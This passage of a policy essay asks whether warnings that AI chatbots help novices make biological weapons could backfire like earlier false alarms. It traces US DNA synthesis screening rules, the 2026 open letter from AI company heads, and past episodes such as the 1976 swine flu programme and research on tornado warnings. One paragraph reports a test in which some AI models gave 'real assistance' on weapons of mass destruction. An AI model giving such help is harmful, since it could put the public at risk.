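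Wiener's own reply to the "sci-fi" charge was weaker. He asked why anyone would oppose a law against something they believed was fiction, and concluded that his opponents knew the threat was real. But a company may oppose a law against an imaginary danger because it would have to spend money to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The null results may have made the bill's biological part easier to dismiss, but the fight was mostly about open models, legal liability and the state's economy.

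### How a rule on DNA fell with an order on AI

Gene synthesis screening shows more clearly what can go wrong. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was about AI in general, and his officials put a rule about DNA in the part on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Laboratories with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened orders and customers.

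The White House science office (OSTP) filled in the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It announced that the framework "helps manage the risks of AI", but the framework is the kind of technology-neutral rule that ITIF praised in an article the next day. Suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences in the same way whether the customer learned about the sequence from a chatbot or a textbook.

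Some members of Congress supported the rule for reasons that had little to do with AI. In April 2024 the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2024) published a letter in favour of the order's screening section. The letter cited advances in biotechnology and the spread of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Five Republicans and five Democrats signed it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy. Screening therefore had support in both parties, but its legal standing depended on an order about AI.

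| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's AI order calls for a screening requirement |
| April 2024 | The White House science office publishes the framework |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds the AI order |
| April 2025 | The requirement is due to take effect |
| May 2025 | President Trump's order on biological research calls for a replacement within 90 days |
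| August 2025 | The deadline passes |
| November 2026 | The White House publishes the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement is due to be in full force |

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the framework, but nobody withdrew the framework itself. A Rutgers University notice gave 29 April 2025 as the framework's effective date. Six days later the president signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which told the science office to "revise or replace" the framework. Epstein and colleagues write that this order cancelled the funding requirement, so the requirement was in force for about a week, if at all. Transformer reported that by February 2026 nobody in the United States had to screen DNA orders.

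The replacement took a long time. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, wrote to the science office to ask whether the replacement existed, noting that more than 400 days had passed since the order (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). A month later the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs Congress on such matters, had not been able to find out whether it did.

Many of the largest companies kept screening voluntarily after the lapse, but companies that screened had to pay for it, and those that didn't could undercut them. Universities had prepared for one set of rules and then had to wait for another. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Scott Weathers (2025) warned of "policy whiplash" between administrations and asked Congress to write the requirement into law.

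There is no sign that the null results contributed to the lapse. President Trump rescinded the AI order as one of a list of "harmful" actions by his predecessor. His officials would probably not have ordered a new version of DNA screening less than four months later if they had concluded from RAND's study that screening was pointless. Active Site's trial came out in February 2026, too late to have affected events in 2025.

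The 15-month delay is harder to explain. Reassuring studies may have made the matter look less pressing, since officials who feared an imminent attack would presumably have worked faster. But general slowness is the simpler explanation, because the White House also took until July 2026 to publish a policy on dangerous research that the same order required. The case for overseeing risky experiments is much older than chatbots, so doubts about AI probably didn't delay that policy.

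The harm came from the Biden administration's decision to put the rule in its AI order, and would have happened whatever the studies of chatbots had found. But no president had acted on the advisers' 2006 proposal until that order gave officials the chance, so without the order there might have been no requirement to lose.

### What is in force now

The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order above a minimum length, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements are being phased in and do not yet fully apply in December 2026. They will take full effect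 about two and a half years after the date of the old requirement.

The new policy is stricter than the one that lapsed. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and their screening software, whereas suppliers previously mostly vouched for themselves. New DNA-making machines must not run any job that approved software has not cleared. A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

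The policy still has large gaps. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting by the journal Science, reports the reactions of three scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt also welcomed it, but found some of the wording vague and hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA.

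DNA screening still falls well short of the goals set by Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want honest customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Progress towards these goals would be useful even if chatbots did not exist.

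The new policy is based on the order about biological research, so a future president could repeal every order on AI without affecting it. But it is still only executive policy, which a president could revise. Bills pending in both chambers of Congress would make screening harder to undo. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

### Did the AI argument lose its standing?

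Officials kept mentioning AI, and advocates kept using it in their arguments. Had officials stopped, or had advocates dropped it because it no longer persuaded anyone, that would have been a milder backlash than the repeal of a biosecurity rule. Some advocates did become more careful about when they said the risks would arrive. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told policymakers that the "present risks" of combining AI with biology "are low", and based its case for government action on what future models might do. This fits the 2024 studies well, although the centre may have chosen the wording for other reasons.

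The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was largely about clearing obstacles for AI companies, so the administration had reason to pick up ITIF's argument and dismiss the biological fears as hype. Instead, the plan warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. It recommended that federally funded institutions use only gene synthesis suppliers that screen orders, and that the government enforce this rather than accept voluntary promises. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, later used the plan to argue for a screening law.

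That combination, light rules for AI and firmer ones for DNA, is close to what ITIF had wanted. The plan also came after the alarming results of spring 2025, when an AI model beat most virologists on a written test, and those results may have influenced it. But biosecurity experts had been recommending firmer rules for DNA for years, so the plan could have included them without new evidence.

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require all suppliers of synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, whoever pays. The bill never mentions artificial intelligence. The senators justify screening by pointing out that DNA synthesis is becoming more sophisticated and easier to get, "along with the ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences". The quoted phrase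 could include AI, but their case doesn't depend on it.

Their announcement, Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), does not mention AI either. It lists endorsements from several companies that make DNA and from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose staff had played down chatbots in 2024. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, say that the commission's recommendation to reform biosecurity oversight partly inspired the senators. The commission clearly still supported work on biosecurity despite its earlier low opinion of chatbots.

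Other supporters made a different case for the same bill. Giovanni Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as a response to "AI-era" risks. Senators can vote for the bill because they worry about AI or, if they think that worry is silly, because screening is sensible anyway.

Supporters of screening put AI at the centre of their case again in June 2026, four months after Active Site's null result. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter to Congress, asked for a law within the session. Quartz (2026) reported that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The letter warned of "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has kept people from making biological weapons "will meaningfully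 erode". Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models doesn't contradict this modest forecast.

Some of the press coverage made stronger claims than the letter. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy" to create biological weapons. The best laboratory trial had found no such thing, which is a fair objection to the headline but not to the letter.

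The letter also attracted people who are hard to suspect of AI hype. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) lists Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, as a signatory. It also quotes another signatory, Ben Brooks, who wrote that the letter brought together "unusual bedfellows". Kapoor could sign because the letter called for checks on DNA but didn't call for new restrictions on AI models. This also meant the proposal put little burden on AI companies, since the duties would fall on other firms. But leaders of DNA companies signed too, so AI companies were not simply pushing duties onto an unwilling industry.

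Three weeks later, Senator Ossoff quoted the letter in his own letter to the science office. He wrote, slightly inaccurately, that AI can now develop synthetic DNA. AI can design a sequence, but somebody must still make it. The two studies he cited were about AI tools that design molecules and proteins. Neither tested whether chatbots help people, so the null results from RAND or Active Site would not have answered his argument.

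AI also appears in the two policies that the White House issued in 2026 under its biology order. The July policy on risky research calls for monitoring AI dangers (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but it generally does not cover purely computer-based work (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, 2026). The November policy on DNA places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Both policies cite AI as one reason for controls on biology, but the controls would make sense without it.

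### What biosecurity gained, and what the studies changed

AI clearly brought biosecurity attention from powerful people. Ten members of Congress signed the letter of April 2024. According to the commission's newsletter, NSCEB (2026), 69 leaders in AI and national security backed the letter of June 2026. These figures don't measure the same thing, and some of the 69 might have signed a letter about DNA that didn't mention AI. Even so, the heads of four rival technology companies would probably not have lobbied together for better records of DNA sales if AI had not been involved.

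National security experts also take the claim seriously. Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. That 70% would include people who think today's chatbots are useless to terrorists but expect better ones soon. The survey is therefore good evidence that the forecast is popular among these experts, but it does not show how many think AI meaningfully increases the risk today.

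It is much harder to say how far the uplift studies influenced what governments did. If American officials had followed the studies closely, they would probably have weakened their measures after each null result. RAND and OpenAI published theirs in January 2024, and the White House issued its screening framework three months later. That timing proves little, because President Biden had ordered the framework before the results came out. Active Site published in February 2026, and a stricter policy followed in November, after officials had had nine months to change their minds.

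Specialists' explanations also leave out the studies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum behind screening to security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. The Congressional Research Service's November briefing mentions uplift only in passing and does not discuss the RAND, OpenAI or Active Site results, so members of Congress who relied on it would not have learned that the trials conflict.

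The studies had more influence on people who follow AI closely. ITIF built its case on the null results of 2024, and AI companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 partly because of their own uplift tests. In government, the rescission of the AI order and the Cotton and Klobuchar bill have other explanations. The studies' influence on the AI Action Plan and the November policy is less certain, since officials may have considered the test results, or seen classified evidence, without citing either.

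Biosecurity seems to have gained least in funding. Private funders paid for a good deal of research on AI and biology, but the government has been less generous. NIST must write the standards for the new DNA policy and test the companies, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts whether the money will come. Transformer reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the health department's staff in 2025 and sharply reduced the capacity of the agencies that track diseases and pay for medical research. Two years of warnings about AI did not prevent those cuts, though there is no sign that doubts about AI caused them. Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, wants more spent on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whether or not someone caused it.

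## What did earlier false alarms do to those who raised them?

No government has yet turned against biosecurity because of the chatbot trials. But the AI claim is only about three years old, and people can take longer than that to decide that a warning was false. Four older warnings show what can happen once they do. Two were about influenza and two about terrorism or war, and the consequences for the people behind them varied widely.

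### Two influenza scares

In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and Americans under 50 had no antibodies to it. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the government had little time to act. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters at the end of the season, which would have stopped production for months. One of the government's vaccine advisers wanted to stockpile the vaccine, but the others wanted to offer it to the whole population, and President Gerald Ford agreed with them.

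The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later studies estimated roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Few people would have worried about so small a risk during a pandemic, but without one it was the vaccine's most visible effect. The government halted the programme in December. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed the director of the CDC, the federal disease agency.

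That director was David Sencer, so his account is not neutral. He and Millar, who also helped run the programme, still think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They blame much of the trouble on poor communication and on the president's decision to announce the plan himself, which made it look political. They also write that the government made all its decisions in public sessions, but a chronology published by the National Academies records that officials who met on 14 February decided not to publicise the discovery, although the news came out within days.

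Califano commissioned a more critical history, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard. They concluded that specialists had put too much confidence in theories built on thin evidence, and that officials had made more decisions at the start than they needed to. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited to see whether the virus spread before vaccinating anyone. Nobody had set out what evidence would justify changing course.

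It is less clear whether the affair did lasting harm. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* refers to "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". But in national health surveys, the share of Americans over 65 who had a yearly flu vaccine rose from about a third in 1989 to about two thirds in 1999. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, started paying for the vaccine in 1993, which must have helped. Distrust left over from 1976 evidently did not prevent the rise.

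In 2009 a different influenza virus did cause a pandemic, and the dispute was over its severity. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the pandemic in June. A year later, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the pandemic's seriousness. The assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. It also worried about drug companies' influence, because WHO had refused to name the experts on its emergency committee or publish their interests.

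The charge of secrecy was fair, but the charge of exaggeration was less so. When Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared the pandemic, she said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days. But WHO had recently removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website's description of a pandemic, and many people still took the word to mean something like 1918. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, though Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that about 284,000 people had died, most of them under 65. That is far fewer than in 1918, but the warning was not a false alarm in the sense that the 1976 one was.

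Fineberg, who had co-written the history of 1976, led an independent review for WHO that reported in 2011. His committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity.

The assembly feared that people would lose confidence in health authorities, with possibly "disastrous" results in a worse pandemic. It had no figures to support this, but there are some from France. The French government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, and fewer than one person in ten took it. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination* (Peretti-Watel et al., 2013) compared national telephone surveys from before and during the affair. The share of French adults under 76 who were unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from 8.5% in 2005 to 38.2% in 2010.

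This is the best evidence from the four episodes that doubt about one warning can spread to a whole field. But many of those 38% objected specifically to the pandemic vaccine, and we can't tell from the surveys how much of the opposition came from anger about exaggeration and how much from worries about safety or cost. The damage also faded. By 2016, about three quarters of French adults favoured vaccination again. Still, if biosecurity lost trust in a similar way just before a severe pandemic, a recovery that took several years could come too late.

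The assembly's own reaction was milder than the French public's. In the same resolution, it accused WHO of exaggeration and asked governments to give the agency stable funding. The politicians wanted WHO to be more open but did not conclude that the world needed less protection against pandemics.

### Smallpox and Iraq

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the military would vaccinate about 500,000 of its people against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories. He also asked civilian health workers to volunteer for the vaccine. Officials hoped to vaccinate up to 500,000 of them within months, and then as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers. Bush said the government had no information that an attack was imminent. But he was preparing for war with Iraq, and that October American intelligence agencies had said there was an even chance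 that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox.

Only about 40,000 civilians ever took the vaccine, 8% of the first target. The armed forces, which could order their members to take it, had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by the end of May 2003. Health workers had good reasons to hesitate. The vaccine has serious side effects, some of the first recipients developed inflammation of the heart, and until April 2003 no law guaranteed compensation to those it harmed. An Institute of Medicine committee found in *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) that the government had never fully explained its reasons to the people it asked to be vaccinated. The committee also thought something had kept the CDC from speaking freely as the country's public health authority, but could not tell what.

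American inspectors found no stocks of biological weapons in Iraq. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search, told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". Peter Bergen, in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, writes that the invasion and the civil war killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. He adds that the affair undermined Americans' faith in their government.

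Even this false alarm did not stop Congress from funding biodefence. In 2004, after Kay's admission, Congress passed Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks. The Senate vote was 99 to 0 and the House vote 414 to 2. Legislators may have blamed the president and the intelligence agencies rather than the scientists who worked on disease. They also had a separate reason to act, because the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed people in their own country, and some had come to the Senate. Health workers seem to have been harder to persuade, perhaps because they had to take the vaccine themselves, while Congress risked only money.

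### The attack expected by 2013

The warning closest in form to the AI claim is a forecast with a date. *World at Risk* (2008) was the report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up. Its executive summary opened by predicting that terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commissioners thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

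Criticism began at once, some of it from inside the commission. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commissioner Henry Sokolski said the prediction depended on a government estimate with an extremely wide range, from no attack at all, to a single letter bomb that killed one person or a few, to a nuclear attack, which was extremely unlikely. Jane Harman, a Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism, said it was time to "retire the fear card". Bob Graham, the former senator who led the commission, replied that the anthrax letters had killed only five people but had cost billions of dollars. The commissioners then opened a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, with the same sentence and repeated it in a January 2010 report to President Obama, which called the assessment unanimous.

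By the end of 2013 no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon. Whether the commission's 2008 forecast was wrong depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a plant poison, to President Obama and a senator, and harmed no one. The forecast was right if those letters count, but nobody who read the report in 2008 would have pictured an attack like that.

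Graham and his deputy, Jim Talent, could hardly have argued that the attack they expected didn't come because the world had acted decisively to prevent it. The commission's forecast did apply only if the world failed to act, but *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) recounts how the two men announced in 2011 that the United States was still unprepared for a large biological attack.

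This seems to have had very little effect. In 2014 another bipartisan group of prominent politicians, led by Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge, formed a panel on biodefence. In 2016 Congress ordered the government to write a national biodefence strategy, which had been the panel's main request. Jefferson and colleagues cite an estimate that the government had spent more than $70 billion on civilian biodefence since 2001.

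Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) helps explain why failed forecasts often do little damage to a forecaster's reputation. Tetlock, a psychologist, collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and compared them with what happened. The experts whom journalists quoted most tended to be less accurate than the others. When their predictions failed, many said they had been nearly right or had only got the timing wrong. Few people keep a list of old predictions, so a forecaster can get attention for a memorable one and seldom has to explain it if it fails.

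### The scholarly case against the warnings

Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control specialist at the University of Maryland, published the most detailed criticism of warnings about biological attacks. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, published through the US Army War College, Leitenberg (2005) accused officials and advocates of "systematically and deliberately" exaggerating the danger for a decade. He wrote that their statistics counted hoaxes as biological events, that their predictions were "unknowable", that their casualty estimates were far too high, and that they made weapons sound much easier to produce than they were. A popular slogan was that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in January 2005 that an attack was inevitable within ten years.

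Leitenberg's main example was Atlantic Storm, a January 2005 exercise in which former politicians played heads of government during a smallpox attack. The organisers, led by Tara O'Toole of the Center for Biosecurity in Pittsburgh, assumed that an al-Qaeda splinter group had obtained the virus and turned it into a powder in a small brewery. Leitenberg compared this with what American forces had found in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had a few pieces of basic equipment and had apparently not begun laboratory work. A former deputy head of the Soviet programme said that even his scientists had never made smallpox powder.

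He also objected to the numbers in an earlier exercise, Dark Winter, where each infected person passed smallpox to ten others, compared with a historical average of three. After three rounds of infection, a rate of ten produces 1,000 new cases for each original one, while a rate of three produces 27. At the higher rate, players could do almost nothing to contain the outbreak. The organisers corrected the rate for Atlantic Storm.

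O'Toole defended her scenario by citing a secret Defense Department project. She said that about four people, only one of them with any training in biology, had used equipment from the internet to make a harmless stand-in for anthrax. Leitenberg replied that the team had eight to ten people, many with postgraduate degrees, and that four or five weapons specialists checked their work. The team's task was to succeed so that the military could learn what signs such a laboratory gives off, not to test whether amateurs could do it.

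The best reply to Leitenberg came from the security analyst Gerald Epstein, who told Congress in 2005 that terrorists' present abilities mattered less than how those abilities were changing. He argued that defences take years to build, and that by the time they were ready, the spread of biotechnology would "inevitably" have brought weapons within terrorists' reach. Leitenberg answered that "inevitably" meant a longer time than "several" years. More than 20 years later, terrorists have still not made such a weapon. Epstein's point that defences take years to build still stands, however, and Leitenberg made much the same complaint about preparations for pandemic influenza.

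Leitenberg blamed exaggeration for two further kinds of harm, one of them to science. He cites figures showing that federal grants for research on six bacteria that might serve as weapons rose from 33 in the late 1990s to 497 between 2001 and 2004, while grants for work on many other microbes fell. These priorities led 758 scientists to sign a letter of protest in 2005. In this case specialists did turn against a biodefence policy, mostly because they were angry about funding.

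The other harm was to security. Leitenberg argued that American officials had themselves interested al-Qaeda's leaders in biological weapons in 1996 and 1997 by repeatedly saying in public how easy the weapons were to make. He considered such talk the most important cause of terrorists' interest. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, made much the same point in a memo, so the idea is more than speculation. It also weakens the usual excuse for exaggeration, that politicians won't pay for protection unless somebody frightens them.

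The people Leitenberg criticised did not suffer for it. O'Toole became head of science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security. Her centre later moved back to Johns Hopkins University, where it began, and is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

Nine years later Jefferson and colleagues, three social scientists at King's College London, made a similar argument about synthetic biology, the attempt to turn biology into a kind of engineering. They identified five "myths":

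1. Synthetic biology makes biology so much easier that terrorists can exploit it.
2. Amateur biologists working at home or in shared laboratories could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools.
3. Cheaper DNA makes it easier to create dangerous organisms.
4. Scientists could use synthetic biology to design radically new pathogens.
5. Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill huge numbers of people.

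They complained that people presented guesses about the future as facts about the present. They did not mean that these claims were simply false, or that there was no threat. They compared biology with aircraft manufacture, where standard parts have not enabled just anyone to build an airliner. Student teams in a well-known competition relied heavily on their professors and often found that standard genetic parts didn't work. Amateurs in Manchester learned that the hardest step in one basic experiment was handling tiny amounts of liquid, which more experienced members had taken weeks to master.

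Jefferson and colleagues also explained why such claims survive. Scientists who promote a new technology promise that it will make biology easy, and security experts believe them and warn that it will be easy for terrorists too. Each group makes the technology sound more powerful, which helps both attract money. Jefferson and colleagues admitted that sociologists like themselves have the opposite interest, since they get work by showing that things are complicated.

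The sceptics could be wrong about trends as well. In 2014 Jefferson and colleagues noted that the price of made-to-order genes had stayed at around 30 cents per letter of DNA since 2008, and cited reasons to doubt that it would soon fall much further. Within a few years one company, Twist Bioscience, was charging less than ten cents. Leitenberg took some of his evidence from officials who warned in 2005 that an avian influenza pandemic could begin within months. The next pandemic came four years later, from a different virus, and was mild enough that European politicians complained the threat had been exaggerated.

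### Do these objections fit the AI claims?

Leitenberg's complaint about amateurs best fits the AI claims. He wrote that people kept predicting what terrorists could do from what professionals find easy. The box of test tubes taken to the White House in 2023 had the same weakness as evidence, because an expert had asked the AI the questions. Virologists' forecasts for Active Site's trial also had this weakness, and greatly overestimated how well novices would do.

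His complaint about statistics also applies to some of the newer evidence. Bergen cites a July 2026 test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers called "real assistance". Those figures count worrying answers but don't show that anyone could have used them, just as a count of anthrax hoaxes doesn't show that anyone had anthrax.

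The objection about tacit knowledge is older than either critique. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who now applies it to chatbots in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, writes that people have said since the 1980s that each new technology would remove the need for expertise. She points to a Soviet factory that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon, even though its staff had samples and full written instructions from the designers. This is good evidence that instructions are not enough. But a factory making tonnes of a stable weapon faces problems that a person trying to start an outbreak may not. A chatbot can also answer questions when something goes wrong, which written instructions cannot.

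Researchers have tested the AI claim by giving people harmless versions of the task and counting how many succeed. They used comparison groups and published the results even when they were disappointing. Most of these older claims were never tested on people. When officials said in 2005 that a few technicians could mount a major attack, nobody ran such a test. Researchers who test their own warnings can correct them before critics do. The relevant AI abilities are also rising, at least on written tests. DNA prices were a measured trend too, but the price of a gene is weak evidence of whether a beginner can use it.

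Bergen gives a different reason for thinking that AI breaks the pattern. He accepts that the old fears about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction were hype, but the new ones feel different to him because they come from the leaders of AI companies, not from politicians. This is a weak argument, since company leaders have their own reasons to make their products sound powerful.

The poor record of earlier predictions still matters. Somebody who knows only that security experts have warned for 40 years that the next technology will make everyone a bioweapons expert should doubt the next such warning. But this record is a reason to ask for better evidence, and it matters less as that evidence arrives. Researchers can test in a trial whether a particular AI model helps a particular group of people, which they can't learn from bad forecasts about gene synthesis.

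### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

Psychologists and weather researchers have directly studied how false alarms affect responses to later warnings. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the best-known early work, his own, in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers in his laboratory that they were about to get an electric shock, then cancelled it and later warned them again. He measured signs of fear such as heart rate and found that people typically reacted less to the second warning than to the first. He called this difference the false alarm effect. But the volunteers could only wait, so the experiments could not show whether people in real danger would stop protecting themselves.

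Tornado warnings offer a better test, because forecasters issue thousands and roughly three quarters are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared parts of the country with different shares of false warnings, allowing for other influences on casualties. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

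These effects are large, and deaths are a more serious measure than heart rates. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

Two later surveys asked people what they did, and the results conflict. Trainor and colleagues interviewed about 800 people by telephone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action. But people's own estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. People seem unlikely to have lost trust because of a rate they had not noticed, though they might have copied neighbours who had stopped reacting.

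Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false tornado alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Research on hurricanes is also somewhat reassuring. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed people on the South Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 had threatened the state but struck further north. Earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they decided to leave.

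So the effect probably exists, but it is weaker and less reliable than the fable suggests. An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, suggests one way to limit it. Volunteers had to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and improved their decisions. If a forecaster puts the chance of ice at 40%, a night without ice is no reason to think the forecaster incompetent.

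None of these people were senators or virologists, and the comparison fails in several ways. A tornado warning is over within an hour or so, and people in some places get several a year, so they can learn from experience how reliable the warnings are. A warning about an engineered pandemic may go decades without a clear result. A family can take shelter in a few minutes, while a new law costs money and makes enemies. Politicians hear warnings through advisers and lobbyists, and may believe whatever suits their other aims. Scientists can read a failed study and judge whether the mistake was reasonable. That might make them more forgiving than the public, or much less forgiving if they decide someone was careless.

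One well-known false alarm involved leaders and experts. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its military readiness, at considerable expense, because it feared an Egyptian attack. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had judged war unlikely, and no attack came. In October he again judged war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked on the 6th, before Israel had called up most of its reserves. Historians disagree about how much the false alarm contributed to Israel's failure to prepare, since Zeira had other reasons for his view. But by many accounts it led Israel's leaders to trust his judgement more the second time.

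That suggests a danger the tornado studies could not detect. Besides harming the people who raised it, a false alarm can give extra authority to those who dismissed it. The sceptics who said in 2024 that chatbots were no help to novices had the stronger case about the models of that time. Officials might therefore trust the same sceptics about later models, even if those are much more capable and the sceptics have not looked at them closely.

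### Which conditions seem to matter

| Warning | What it asked of people | How certain it sounded | Outside review | Clearest damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Everyone to take a vaccine | A pandemic was possible | 1978 | CDC director lost his job |
| Smallpox, 2002–03 | Health workers to volunteer for a vaccine | No attack known to be imminent | 2005 | Volunteers stayed away |
| Terrorist attack by 2013 | Nothing | More likely than not | No prominent one | Very little |
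| Influenza, 2009 | Millions to take a vaccine | A pandemic, probably moderate | 2011 | Hostility to vaccines in France |

The clearest difference between these cases is how much ordinary people had to do or give up because of the warning. When a warning led officials to ask people to take a vaccine, the reaction was strong, and side effects made it stronger. The public didn't have to do anything about the forecast for 2013, and almost nobody complained when it failed. The 758 scientists who protested in 2005 also fit this pattern, since they thought biodefence was taking money from other research. If this pattern holds, biologists whose questions a chatbot refuses to answer are more likely to resent an exaggerated AI claim than members of the public, who have mostly not had to give anything up because of it.

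LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment supports giving probabilities, but the warning that sounded most certain, the forecast for 2013, did the least damage. The scientists of 1976 spoke only of a possible pandemic, but that did not protect them, because the president then appeared beside famous vaccine researchers and urged every American to take the vaccine. Careful wording helps only if it reaches the public. In the debate about AI, headlines have often turned forecasts into claims about the present, much as Jefferson and colleagues described for synthetic biology.

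There is least evidence on whether admitting a mistake helps. WHO's European critics were plainly angry that it had been "highly defensive" and had refused to revise its view of the danger, and they might have been kinder if it had done so promptly. But the commissioners who expected an attack by 2013 never had to admit anything and hardly suffered. Keeping quiet about an error may therefore work when most people have forgotten the warning, but it is much less likely to work for the claims about AI, because researchers keep testing them and publishing the results.

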